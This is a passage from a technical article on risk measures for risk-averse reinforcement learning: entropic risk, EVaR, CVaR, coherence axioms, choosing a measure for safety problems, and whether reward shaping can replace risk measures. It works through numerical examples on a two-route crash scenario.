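−βE[R] + (β²/2)(E[R²] − E[R]²) − …,

and the bracket is the variance. Multiplying by −1/β gives

Ent_β(R) = E[R] − (β/2) Var(R) + (β²/6) E[(R − E[R])³] − …

Prashanth and Fu use the first two terms, in the version for costs, to explain why entropic risk implicitly trades the mean against the variance. They add that the full measure also contains all the higher moments. At β = 0.01, the short route's higher moments change which route the measure favours. The first two terms give the short route a value of 7 − 0.005 × 171 = 6.145, which would favour it, but its exact value is 5.97, so the measure favours the long route.

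Most of the gap comes from the third term, which reflects the distribution's skewness, or lopsidedness. The cube of a crash's distance from the mean is −185,193, and even after multiplying by 0.05 it is far larger in magnitude than the contribution of the good runs. The third term is −0.154, which lowers the total to 5.99. For the lottery route the skewness has the opposite sign and the exact value is 6.28, so entropic risk distinguishes two routes with the same mean and variance. The mean-variance approximation is exact for normal returns because their higher terms are all zero. On the short route it gets worse quickly as β rises. At β = 0.1 it gives −1.55, while the true value is −20.5.

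Like λ, the parameter β depends on the units of reward, and few people have a natural feeling for what β = 0.01 means. Entropic value at risk (EVaR) replaces it with a fraction α of runs. Ahmadi-Javid introduced it in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012), using a classic result called the Chernoff bound. Whenever R ≤ t, the quantity exp(β(t − R)) is at least 1, so its mean is at least the probability of that event:

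P(R ≤ t) ≤ exp(βt) E[exp(−βR)].

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for t gives t = Ent_β(R) + (log α)/β. The return falls to this t or below on at most a fraction α of runs. Each β gives a different guarantee, and EVaR is the best of them:

EVaR_α(R) = the highest value, over all β > 0, of Ent_β(R) + (log α)/β.

For the short route at α = 0.1, the best β is about 0.083. At that β, the entropic risk is −15.5 and the second term is −27.6, so EVaR is about −43.1. For the long route, the second term approaches zero as β grows, which leaves an EVaR of 6.

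Petrik shows that VaR, CVaR and EVaR always come in this order at the same α, with EVaR the lowest. On the short route at 10% they are 10, −20 and −43.1. EVaR is therefore a very poor estimate of VaR here, but it has an advantage as a measure in its own right because it responds to parts of the distribution outside the tail. If half of the good runs on the short route returned 20 instead of 10, the worst 10% of runs would stay the same, so CVaR would remain at −20, but EVaR would rise to about −42.7. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2019), in *Portfolio optimization with entropic value-at-risk*, list this sensitivity to improvements, which holds strictly for all continuous distributions, as a property that VaR and CVaR lack.

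### A shared formula

CVaR and entropic risk look unrelated, but both are examples of an optimised certainty equivalent:

max over η of { η + E[u(R − η)] }.

This can be read as the agent taking a sure amount η out of the gamble and applying a utility function u to whatever is left. Choosing u(t) = −(−t)₊/α, which ignores gains and multiplies losses by 1/α, gives Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with η in place of z. Choosing u(t) = (1 − exp(−βt))/β gives entropic risk. A utility of 0 for gains and minus infinity for losses gives the worst case, because any η above the lowest possible return would make the expected utility minus infinity.

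*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* lists the mean minus half the variance as a further member, with u(t) = t − t²/2 up to t = 1 and ½ beyond that. Without the cut-off, the parabola would fall after t = 1, and a higher return would mean less utility. With the cut-off, the shared formula is guaranteed to equal the mean minus half the variance only if no return is more than 1 above the mean. On the short route, good runs are 3 above the mean, and the shared formula gives −40.5, whereas the mean minus half the variance is −78.5. Unlike the mean minus half the variance, the measure with the cut-off never falls when a return improves.

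### Other ways to weight returns

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all the returns, with weights that never increase from the worst return to the best. In symbols, it is ∫₀¹ φ(q) F⁻¹(q) dq, where F⁻¹(q) is the return at quantile q and the weights φ(q) integrate to 1. CVaR is the special case that gives equal weight to everything in the tail and none to the rest. Prashanth and Fu point out that a spectral measure can instead put more weight on larger losses within the tail.

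Gini deviation is the alternative to variance that Luo and colleagues propose. It is half the average gap between two independent runs, ½E|R₁ − R₂|. Two runs on the short route differ with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and then by 60, so the Gini deviation is 2.85. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies it by ten as well, so the choice between routes no longer depends on the units. Gini deviation is still symmetric, however, and the lottery route also scores 2.85. (Luo and colleagues print an inequality by which variance is always at least √3 times Gini deviation. It holds for the standard deviation, but it can fail for the variance, as it does for a fair bet between 0 and 1.)

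Subtracting Gini deviation from the mean gives the average return from the worse of two runs, which is 7 − 2.85 = 4.15 for the short route. This measure is also spectral, with weights φ(q) = 2(1 − q) that fall steadily from the worst return to the best.

Expectiles generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. The expectile at level τ is the number e for which the expected gain above e, weighted by τ, equals the expected shortfall below e, weighted by 1 − τ, so that τE[(R − e)₊] = (1 − τ)E[(e − R)₊]. At τ = 0.5 it is the mean, and lower levels are risk-averse. The short route's expectile at τ = 0.1 is −9.29. The long route has the higher expectile for every τ below about 0.42.

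Cumulative prospect theory, which Prashanth and Fu include among their risk measures, is meant to describe how people choose. It inflates small probabilities and deflates large ones before averaging. With the weighting curve they plot, a 5% chance counts as about 11% and a 95% chance as about 85%. If gains and losses are not otherwise adjusted, the short route scores 10 × 0.85 − 50 × 0.11, or about 2.9. But small chances of a large gain are inflated too, so the lottery route scores 10.7, well above its mean of 7. An agent with these preferences avoids the risk of a crash but seeks the lottery's rare win, so it is not risk-averse in the sense used here.

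### The values side by side

In the table below, the short route scores best only under expected return, VaR and mean minus variance. This partly reflects the chosen settings, since the short route would also score best under CVaR at α = 0.8, with 6.25, and entropic risk at β = 0.005, with 6.53. An asterisk marks the penalties, for which lower is better.

| Measure | Short route | Lottery route | Long route | Short or long? |
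|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 7 | 7 | 6 | short |
| Variance* | 171 | 171 | 0 | long |
| Mean − λ × variance, λ = 0.005 | 6.145 | 6.145 | 6 | short |
| Sharpe ratio, benchmark 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | infinite | long |
| Shortfall below 0* | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | long |
| Semivariance below 0* | 125 | 0 | 0 | long |
| VaR at 10% | 10 | 4 | 6 | short |
| CVaR at 10% | −20 | 4 | 6 | long |
| Worst case | −50 | 4 | 6 | long |
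| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 5.97 | 6.28 | 6 | long |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | −20.5 | 4.51 | 6 | long |
| EVaR at 10% | −43.1 | 4 | 6 | long |
| Mean − Gini deviation | 4.15 | 4.15 | 6 | long |
| Expectile, τ = 0.1 | −9.29 | 4.35 | 6 | long |
| Prospect-theory weights | 2.9 | 10.7 | 6 | long |

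## Which measure suits which safety problem?

The measures differ on the short route, so an operator needs a reason to choose one over another. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) observes that the meaning of "risk" depends on the measure chosen. Mathematicians have tried to narrow the choice with axioms, which are properties that any sensible measure ought to have. Axioms rule out some popular measures but leave many others, and the choice among those depends on the kind of harm the operator fears.

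### Four axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed the best-known list and called a measure coherent if it satisfies all four axioms. They wrote about finance. For a measure ρ of returns, where higher is better, the axioms are:

- Monotonicity: if one policy returns at least as much as another whatever happens, its score is at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount c to every return adds c to the score, so ρ(R + c) = ρ(R) + c.
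- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every return by a positive number k multiplies the score by k, so ρ(kR) = kρ(R).
- Superadditivity: two gambles taken together score at least the sum of their separate scores, so ρ(R + S) ≥ ρ(R) + ρ(S). (For losses the inequality reverses, and the name becomes subadditivity.)

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) explain the axioms through an imaginary agency that certifies robots. Each owner must deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause, and the size of the deposit measures the risk. If one robot causes lower costs than another in both sunshine and rain, its deposit should not be larger. Adding a guaranteed fee of $100 should raise the deposit by $100. Counting in cents instead of dollars should multiply the deposit figure by 100. The deposit for two robots together should not exceed the sum of their separate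 deposits, since one robot may do well when the other fails.

Mean minus variance fails the first axiom. Suppose that one policy always returns 0 and another returns 0 or 100 with equal probability. The second can never do worse. Its mean is 50 and its variance 2,500, so with λ = 0.05 it scores 50 − 125 = −75, and the agent turns down a free chance of 100. Majumdar and Pavone give a less extreme example, with four equally likely disturbances. One controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. Mean plus variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimises it picks the controller that is never cheaper. (They also list translation invariance among the measure's failures, which is a slip: a fixed amount shifts the mean and leaves the variance alone.)

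A simple repair is to combine the mean with a one-sided deviation, which Wang and Chapman point out is coherent if the weight on the deviation is at most 1. For returns, this means subtracting the square root of the semivariance around the mean. With a weight of 1, the short route scores 7 − 12.75 = −5.75 and the lottery route scores 7 − 2.92 = 4.08, so the two routes also no longer have equal scores.

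VaR is not superadditive, meaning that the VaR of a total return can be lower than the sum of the individual VaRs. Suppose two vehicles in a fleet crash independently, each with probability 0.04, and each returns −50 if it crashes and 10 otherwise. At the 5% level each vehicle has a VaR of 10, because its crash probability is below 5%. But the chance that at least one of them crashes is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%, so the VaR of their total return is −40, far below 10 + 10 = 20. An operator who used VaR to check each vehicle separately would find nothing wrong with either. CVaR does satisfy superadditivity in this example, since it is −38 for each vehicle and about −41.9 for the total, well above −38 − 38 = −76.

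| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Superadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return, worst case, CVaR, EVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean − Gini deviation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Expectile, τ up to 0.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Entropic risk | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mean − λ × shortfall below 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
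| Mean − λ × variance | no | yes | no | no |

### Coherent measures as lowest means

Every coherent measure has a second description, called its dual representation:

ρ(R) = the lowest value of E_q[R] over all distributions q in a set Q.

Each distribution q in Q assigns different probabilities to the same outcomes. A policy's score is its lowest mean return under any distribution in Q. This score is the expected return when Q contains only the true distribution, and the worst-case return when Q contains every distribution over the possible outcomes.

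For CVaR, Q contains every distribution that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. At α = 0.1, a probability can rise at most tenfold. The lowest mean comes from raising the probabilities of the worst outcomes as far as the cap allows, so the probability of a crash rises from 0.05 to 0.5 and that of a good run falls from 0.95 to 0.5. The mean is then 0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × 10 = −20, the same CVaR as before.

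EVaR limits the total distortion rather than the distortion of each outcome. It caps relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, at log(1/α). At α = 0.1, the crash probability can rise to about 0.885, and the mean then falls to −43.1.

The dual representation helps explain superadditivity. We score two gambles separately by using the worst distribution for each, but we must use the same distribution for both when we score their sum, so the result is at least the sum of the two separate minimums.

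It also lets an engineer build a measure directly from scenarios. If the best estimate of the crash rate is 5% but nobody can exclude 20%, Q can contain every rate from 5% to 20%. The short route then scores 10 − 60 × 0.2 = −2.

### Should robots use coherent measures?

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should satisfy the axioms, because a robot that breaks them can behave in ways that people would find unreasonable and unsafe. They point to banking as a precedent. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

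Adding two optional axioms from the finance literature to the four that define a coherent risk measure leaves exactly the spectral measures, each of which is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The first axiom requires policies with the same return distribution to get the same score. The second requires that combining two gambles that always rise and fall together brings no benefit.

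Roboticists have partly followed this advice. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) considers only coherent measures and chooses CVaR because it can distinguish between tail events. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, also favour coherent measures. They consider VaR's lack of coherence a drawback wherever a robot must assess several risks jointly, though they accept that VaR is sometimes appropriate.

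The argument from monotonicity seems decisive, since it is hard to imagine an operator who wants an agent to refuse free money. Superadditivity is more doubtful. Majumdar and Pavone themselves describe a humanoid robot whose cost is the sum of two penalties, one for leaning and one for looking away from a target. The robot cannot do one task without the other, so it is unclear what separate scores would mean. They ask whether such low-level tasks need this axiom.

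Different sets of axioms lead to different measures. Wang and Zitikis (2020) proposed another set of four to characterise CVaR, including one under which concentrating risks in one place earns no reward. They note that other researchers had already characterised VaR by axioms. The choice between the two measures therefore depends on whether each axiom suits the task.

### When harm grows faster than its size

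Positive homogeneity has drawn the most criticism. Föllmer and Schied, in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, observe that risk may grow faster than the size of a position, for instance because a very large holding is hard to sell. Scandolo and Acerbi, in *Liquidity and coherent risk measures*, argue that doubling a portfolio should often more than double its risk. Physical harm can also grow disproportionately, since a hospital that copes with one crash may not cope with ten on the same night.

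Under this axiom, an agent that can choose its own stakes can end up raising them without limit. At α = 0.5 the short route has a CVaR of 4. At a thousand times the stakes its CVaR is 4,000, so the agent prefers the higher stakes even though a crash would now mean a loss of 50,000. *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) finds a related problem in finance and concludes that regulators should move beyond positively homogeneous measures when limiting portfolio risk.

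Under entropic risk with β = 0.01, by contrast, the short route scores 5.97 at normal stakes, 9.02 at double, 7.49 at triple and −0.62 at quadruple, so the agent would stop raising the stakes at around double. Entropic risk belongs to a wider class that Föllmer and Schied introduced by replacing positive homogeneity and superadditivity with one weaker condition. In terms of returns, a weighted average of two gambles must score at least as high as the same weighted average of their scores. This condition still rewards diversification but lets risk aversion grow with the stakes.

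Majumdar and Pavone defend the axiom by arguing that scaling all costs merely changes the units. That is correct if the reward already measures harm. If ten crashes on one night are more than ten times as bad as one, the reward should penalise them more than ten times as much, and CVaR would then reflect the extra harm. The objection is therefore strongest when the reward counts something else, such as dollars or vehicles, and nobody has worked out how harm grows with it.

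### What CVaR leaves out

Akella and colleagues define a tail measure as one that gives equal scores to any two distributions with the same worst fraction α. CVaR fits this definition, so if the good runs on the short route returned 1,000 instead of 10, that route's CVaR at 5% would still be −50, and the agent would still take the long route for a return of 6. Akella and colleagues also list EVaR as a tail measure, but it responds to returns outside the tail.

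An easy remedy is to take a weighted average of CVaR and the mean. With weight w on CVaR at 10% and the rest on the mean, the short route scores 7 − 27w. The long route scores higher once w exceeds 1/27, or about 4%, so a small weight on the tail is enough to avoid the crash. The mixture is still coherent, and an agent that maximises it benefits from better ordinary runs.

Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019), in *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that coherent measures miss what some users need. In their example, a gambler bets a dollar on a fair coin in each round and stops when bankrupt. The risk that matters is the probability of bankruptcy within a given number of rounds, but the gambler closest to bankruptcy has the lowest variance, because the game may soon stop.

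In a three-round version, the gambler who is more likely to go bankrupt looks safer by both variance and CVaR. A gambler who starts with $1 goes bankrupt with probability 62.5%, while one who starts with $4 cannot go bankrupt in three rounds. But the first can lose only $1 and the second can lose $3. If the return is the gambler's winnings, the variance is 2 for the first and 3 for the second, and the CVaR at 10% is −1 and −3 respectively.

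Much of this failure comes from the choice of return. If the return is the final fortune instead of the winnings, CVaR at 10% is 0 for the first gambler and 1 for the second, which ranks them correctly. But a gambler who starts with $2 and has a 25% chance of bankruptcy still has a CVaR of 0, the same as the gambler with a 62.5% chance.

### Matching the measure to the harm

A bankruptcy limit is best written as a limit on the probability of bankruptcy, which is a chance constraint. VaR can express the same constraint, because VaR at level α is at least 0 exactly when the return is at least 0 with probability 1 − α or more. Majumdar and Pavone likewise consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for harms that vary in severity.

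VaR also suits a guaranteed service level. A promise that 95% of deliveries will arrive within an hour concerns how often the firm is late, not how late it is. If each delivery passes through two depots, the firm should apply the measure to the whole journey, because if each depot is on time for 95% of deliveries and their delays are independent, only about 90% of deliveries pass through both on time. If the firm compensates customers for each hour of delay, the length of the delay matters and CVaR is the better choice.

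CVaR is a good default for a rare crash whose probability and severity are roughly known. Wang and Chapman recommend it for the highest water level in a flood-control system, where variance would penalise unusually low water as much as unusually high water. For a car, they would use different measures for different quantities. Variance may suit the car's distance from its planned path in ordinary driving, but in a collision the passengers' peak acceleration matters more.

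Choosing a measure is hardest when the tail of the return distribution is unknown. EVaR is more cautious than CVaR, but both need a return distribution, and neither can account for crashes that are missing from the data. The worst-case measure needs only limits on what can happen, not probabilities. Wang and Chapman consider it suitable if engineers know those limits, the limits don't change, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. They credit it with great success in aerospace. It may be useless on an open road because, as Majumdar and Pavone remark, a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. A set of scenarios, such as the range of crash rates from 5% to 20%, is often a workable compromise.

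The choice can also depend on how easily an agent can learn the measure. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* (Delage, 2025) highlights Bellini and Bignozzi's result that expectiles are the only coherent measures an agent can estimate by minimising an average error score, as in ordinary regression. But expectiles are harder to explain to an operator than the mean of the worst 5% of runs.

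### Setting the level of risk aversion

The level α is a fraction of runs, but its effect depends on how often disasters happen. If the short route has a crash probability p below α, its CVaR is 10 − 60p/α, which falls below 6 when α is less than 15p. An agent with α = 0.05 therefore accepts a crash rate of one in a thousand, and the operator must set α below 0.015 to make it reject that rate. Lower levels need more data, because a thousand runs contain only about ten from the worst 1%.

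One practical method is to ask the operator for the highest acceptable crash rate and solve for the parameter. If the answer for the short route is 1%, α is 0.15 for CVaR, or β is about 0.054 for entropic risk. These settings give the same crash threshold here, but they diverge when the harm changes. If a crash returned −500 instead of −50, the CVaR agent would accept the short route up to a crash rate of about one in 850, while the entropic agent would refuse it even at one in a trillion. The operator should consider several such questions before choosing a measure, and recalculate β whenever the units of reward change.

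Who should set an agent's attitude to risk is partly an ethical question. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners who agree on how good two restaurants are and on the chance of getting a table, yet choose differently because one minds a wasted trip more. An AI assistant that books for them would need to know their attitudes to risk as well as their tastes. The paper contrasts proxy agents, which copy their user's attitude as a personal assistant might, with off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude the developer fixes or tightly limits. It compares these limits with the professional standards that govern lawyers.

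Some systems let the user decide how much risk to accept. The controller in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) discards every action whose predicted risk exceeds the user's threshold, and takes the least risky action if none passes. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning a risk measure from how people assess risk in the task at hand. Neither approach is straightforward. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that people's hypothetical choices do not predict their real ones, and that different methods of questioning give inconsistent answers.

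The proxy model is reasonable when the user bears the losses, as with a restaurant table. It is much harder to defend for a vehicle that might hit a pedestrian who had no say in α. There, a regulator or developer could set a maximum α and let users choose a lower one.

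## Could a different reward do the same job?

All the risk measures leave the reward unchanged and change how the agent scores returns. A defender of expected return can object that if crashes are so bad, the designer should give them a larger penalty in the reward and keep maximising the mean.

Changing the reward works in the two-route example. If a crash returns c instead of −50, the short route's mean return is 9.5 + 0.05c. This is below the long route's mean of 6 whenever c is below −70, so a risk-neutral agent then takes the long route.

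A penalty can even match a risk measure exactly. An operator who accepts the short route up to a crash rate of 1% can use either CVaR at α = 0.15 or expected return with the value of a crash set to −390. For any crash probability p up to 15%, both methods score the short route at 10 − 400p. Above 15%, both score it below 6, so the two methods always make the same choice between these two roads.

### The reward hypothesis and its premises

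This defence rests on the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what conditions a person's goals must meet for this to be true. It builds on a theorem about preferences between gambles, with four premises, that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

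Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who has no view on how justice compares with mercy violates it, because having no view is different from being indifferent, as one might be between an apple and a banana. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals that are incomparable or lack a common measure.

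Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This rules out preferences that run in a circle.

Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with a third in the same proportion. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The chocolate is the same in both cases, so it should make no difference.

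Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. On the roads, this means that at some break-even crash rate p, the short route is exactly as good as the long one. The right value for a crash is then 10 − 4/p, which is −70 if the break-even rate is 5% and −3,990 if it is 0.1%. An operator who rejects the short route at every crash rate above zero has no break-even rate, so no finite penalty can represent that preference.

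The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four premises exactly when some utility function u gives the preferred gamble the higher mean utility. Since u can be curved, these preferences can be risk-averse over returns. The preferences of an agent that maximises the entropic risk measure satisfy all four premises, because the agent ranks gambles by the mean of −exp(−βR).

Choosing the penalty well is harder than the theorem makes it look. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used break-even points to check published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards that they could evaluate, seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States,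 and the strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing video game.)

Risk aversion would not fix the problem with the seven worst reward functions. If a crash gives a higher return than staying parked, and a successful trip gives a higher return still, then even an agent that maximises its worst-case return will set off.

Larger penalties can also disrupt learning. An agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that its best option is not to move, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving gets better. Another limit, which CVaR shares, is that an agent learns directly only from the bad outcomes it samples. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) note in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic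 Inference* that standard training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it, which happens less often as training succeeds.

### Utility of a total

In the theorem, utility applies to a whole run, but an agent receives its reward step by step. Suppose that a vehicle makes several trips a day and the operator cares about the day's total, with an overall loss counting double. Before the last trip, a vehicle that has earned nothing should take the long route, which has a utility of 6, compared with a mean utility of 4.5 for the short one. A vehicle that has already earned 50 would finish the day with 56 on the long route. On the short route it would finish with 60, or 0 after a crash, for a mean of 57, so it should take the short route. The same is true of any vehicle that has earned more than 30.

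A reward is Markov if it depends only on the agent's current state and action. If the state records the vehicle's position but not its earnings, a Markov reward cannot produce this behaviour, because the value of each route does not depend on what happened earlier in the day.

Bowling and colleagues show that the four premises guarantee that a reward exists if it may depend on the whole history. The designer sets the reward at each step equal to the change in utility that the step brings, so the rewards add up to the utility of the run. A Markov reward needs a fifth premise, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Under this premise, putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step but not on the futures. They prove that a Markov reward exists exactly when all five premises hold, and they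 have formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

The vehicle's operator violates the fifth premise. The long route is better by 1.5 with no earlier earnings, but worse by 1 after a step that earns 50. Multiplying 1.5 by a factor from 0 to 1 cannot give −1.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank every sequence of states and actions in the same order, then one reward's return equals the other's multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. So, except in trivial cases, no Markov reward has a return equal to the exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of another reward's return. These are the standard utility functions for modelling risk aversion.

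The theorem covers all sequences, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped problem, where only one path leads to each end point, a designer can transform the return freely by changing the rewards at the end points. The two-route example is a tree, which is why the penalty of −390 worked. Skalse and Abate reply that the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the altered reward would not have the same effect in another one.

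Skalse and Abate accept that, for any deterministic policy, some Markov reward makes it optimal. For example, the designer can give a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for every other action. But a designer who can write that reward already knows what the agent should do. Agents in complex environments also rarely find the best policy, so Skalse and Abate judge a reward by how it ranks all policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that determine whether a Markov reward can express a given task and, if so, construct one.

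A more general solution is to include the running total in the state and make the reward for each step the change in the utility of that total. The reward for a crash is then −100 for a vehicle that has earned nothing, and −50 for one that has earned 50. This reward is Markov because the state now includes the earnings. It does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which relies on sequences that cannot occur once the state includes a total, such as one in which the total jumps from 5 to 90 after a reward of 1.

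Discounting complicates the construction. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) keep a running total that they rescale at every step. They prove that a designed reward can then reproduce only utilities that keep their shape under rescaling. The shortfall below zero keeps its shape, but exponential utility does not, so an agent with exponential utility must also track how much discounting has occurred.

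### A preference that no utility reproduces

CVaR conflicts with expected utility more deeply, because it breaks the independence premise. Take α = 0.6, and a gamble that returns 20 with probability 0.7 and −5 with probability 0.3. The worst 60% of runs consist of the 30% that return −5 and another 30% that return 20, so

CVaR = (0.3 × (−5) + 0.3 × 20) / 0.6 = 7.5.

The gamble beats a sure return of 0. Now toss a fair coin first. On tails the agent gets −10, and on heads it gets whichever option it chose. With the gamble, the worst 60% of runs are the 50% that return −10 and another 10% that return −5. With the sure 0, they are the 50% that return −10 and another 10% that return 0. The scores are

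gamble: (0.5 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−5)) / 0.6 = −9.17

sure 0: (0.5 × (−10) + 0.1 × 0) / 0.6 = −8.33

The preference has reversed because the return of −10 fills most of the tail and leaves no room for the gamble's return of 20. The gamble's risk therefore affects the agent's choice, but its reward does not.

No utility function can produce both choices. The first choice requires 0.7u(20) + 0.3u(−5) to be greater than u(0). Halving both sides and adding 0.5u(−10) to each gives the mean utilities with the coin toss, and the gamble's is still higher. A reward that depends on the whole history also ranks policies by a mean utility, so no reward has an expected total that ranks all policies as CVaR does.

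Mixing the same good outcome into two options can reverse their ranking. In an example from Ávila Pires and colleagues with α = 0.5, a sure 0 scores 0 and an even bet between −1 and 2 scores −1, so the sure 0 ranks higher. If each is mixed half and half with a sure 2, the mixture with the bet scores 0.5 and the mixture with the sure 0 scores 0, so the bet ranks higher.

Bowling and colleagues show that limits on cost also violate independence. Under the 1% limit on crashes discussed earlier, the long route is better than the short one, which exceeds the limit. But taking the short route on one run in five and the long route on the rest is better than always taking the long route, because this mixture meets the limit and has a higher mean, 6.2.

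Bowling and colleagues also discuss a variance penalty, using an agent that receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They trace the difficulty to the fifth premise and recommend adding to the state. The state can then record the first reward, but a variance penalty still violates independence. For example, the earlier agent turned down a free chance of 100, even though it would prefer a sure 100 to a sure 0.

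### Maximising CVaR with an ordinary reward

Although no reward reproduces CVaR's whole ranking, an agent can find the policy with the highest CVaR by solving a series of ordinary problems. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, showed how, using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which gives CVaR as a maximum over thresholds z. For returns, the method is:

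1. Fix a threshold z.
2. Add to the state the amount still needed to reach z. After each reward r, subtract r from this amount, and divide by γ if there is discounting.
3. Pay nothing during the run. At the end, pay −(z − R)₊, which is minus the shortfall below z.
4. Find the policy with the highest expected payment, and calculate z − E[(z − R)₊]/α for it.
5. Repeat for other values of z and keep the policy with the highest result.

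For a fixed z, the payment is a fixed utility of the total, so the Bellman equation applies. The search over z finds the best policy because the order of the two maximisations, over policies and over thresholds, makes no difference. With the coin toss and α = 0.6, the calculation gives:

| Threshold z | Best choice on heads | Mean shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | either | 0 | −10 |
| −5 | either | 2.5 | −9.17 |
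| 0 | sure 0 | 5 | −8.33 |
| 5 | gamble | 9 | −10 |
| 20 | gamble | 18.75 | −11.25 |

With the coin toss, the best threshold is 0 and the best policy takes the guaranteed 0. Without it, the best threshold is 20 and the best policy takes the gamble. Each choice maximises a fixed utility, but the toss changes which utility the search selects.

Bäuerle and Ott tried the method on a casino game. A gambler starts with 5 units and plays five rounds, each with an 80% chance of winning, and can bet any whole number of the units they have left. Expected capital is highest if the gambler bets everything every time, which yields 160 units about a third of the time and nothing otherwise. The policy that maximises the mean of the worst 51% of runs raises that mean from 0 to about 12.3. The policy that maximises the mean of the worst 2.5% is never to bet.

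This approach takes more computation because each threshold requires solving a separate decision problem. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) confirm that methods based on the running total are correct, but note that researchers have considered them inefficient because the total is continuous.

For some goals, the target return is given, so there is no need to search for it. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) maximises the probability of reaching such a target, such as arriving within a time budget. This only requires including the remaining amount in the agent's state and giving a reward of 1 if the agent succeeds.

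### Is it irrational to break independence?

Critics of CVaR can ask why a loss on tails should affect a choice the agent faces only on heads. This matters in practice because an agent that recalculates CVaR during a run may abandon its own plan. Before the toss, the best plan is to take the sure 0 if the coin lands heads. After heads, a return of −10 is no longer possible, so the gamble scores 7.5 and the agent takes it. By the CVaR calculated before the toss, this behaviour scores −9.17, while the original plan scores −8.33.

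Someone could exploit this. Before the toss, an agent that foresees its change of mind would pay 0.5 to have the gamble removed, since −8.83 is better than −9.17. If the coin lands heads, it would pay another 1 to get the gamble back, since 6.5 is better than 0. It would then have paid 1.5 for a gamble it could have kept for nothing.

Bäuerle and Ott avoid this problem by holding the threshold fixed instead of the level α. An agent that keeps z = 0 after the toss still prefers the sure 0 and would give up no reward to recover the gamble. From then on it maximises a fixed utility, so its choices satisfy independence. But it turns down a gamble with a mean of 12.5 because of a loss that did not happen.

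Defenders of CVaR can also point out that a 1% limit on crashes violates independence, and that few people would call a regulator irrational for setting one. A critic can answer that a crash is just as bad for its victim however careful the rest of the fleet is, so every crash should carry the same penalty. Psychologists have found many ways in which people violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern premises, but Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave is a separate question from how they can rationally state their goals.

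The case for changing the reward instead is strong when the operator knows how bad each total reward would be. A curved utility function, combined with a running total of reward, can then express even an aversion to bankruptcy without violating the independence axiom. CVaR is easier to defend when the operator can't supply a utility function but can say what fraction of runs, starting from the worst, the agent should try to improve. The optimisation then sets the threshold that separates those runs from the others, and the agent should keep to that threshold until the run ends.

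## Can the best risk-averse policy be computed?

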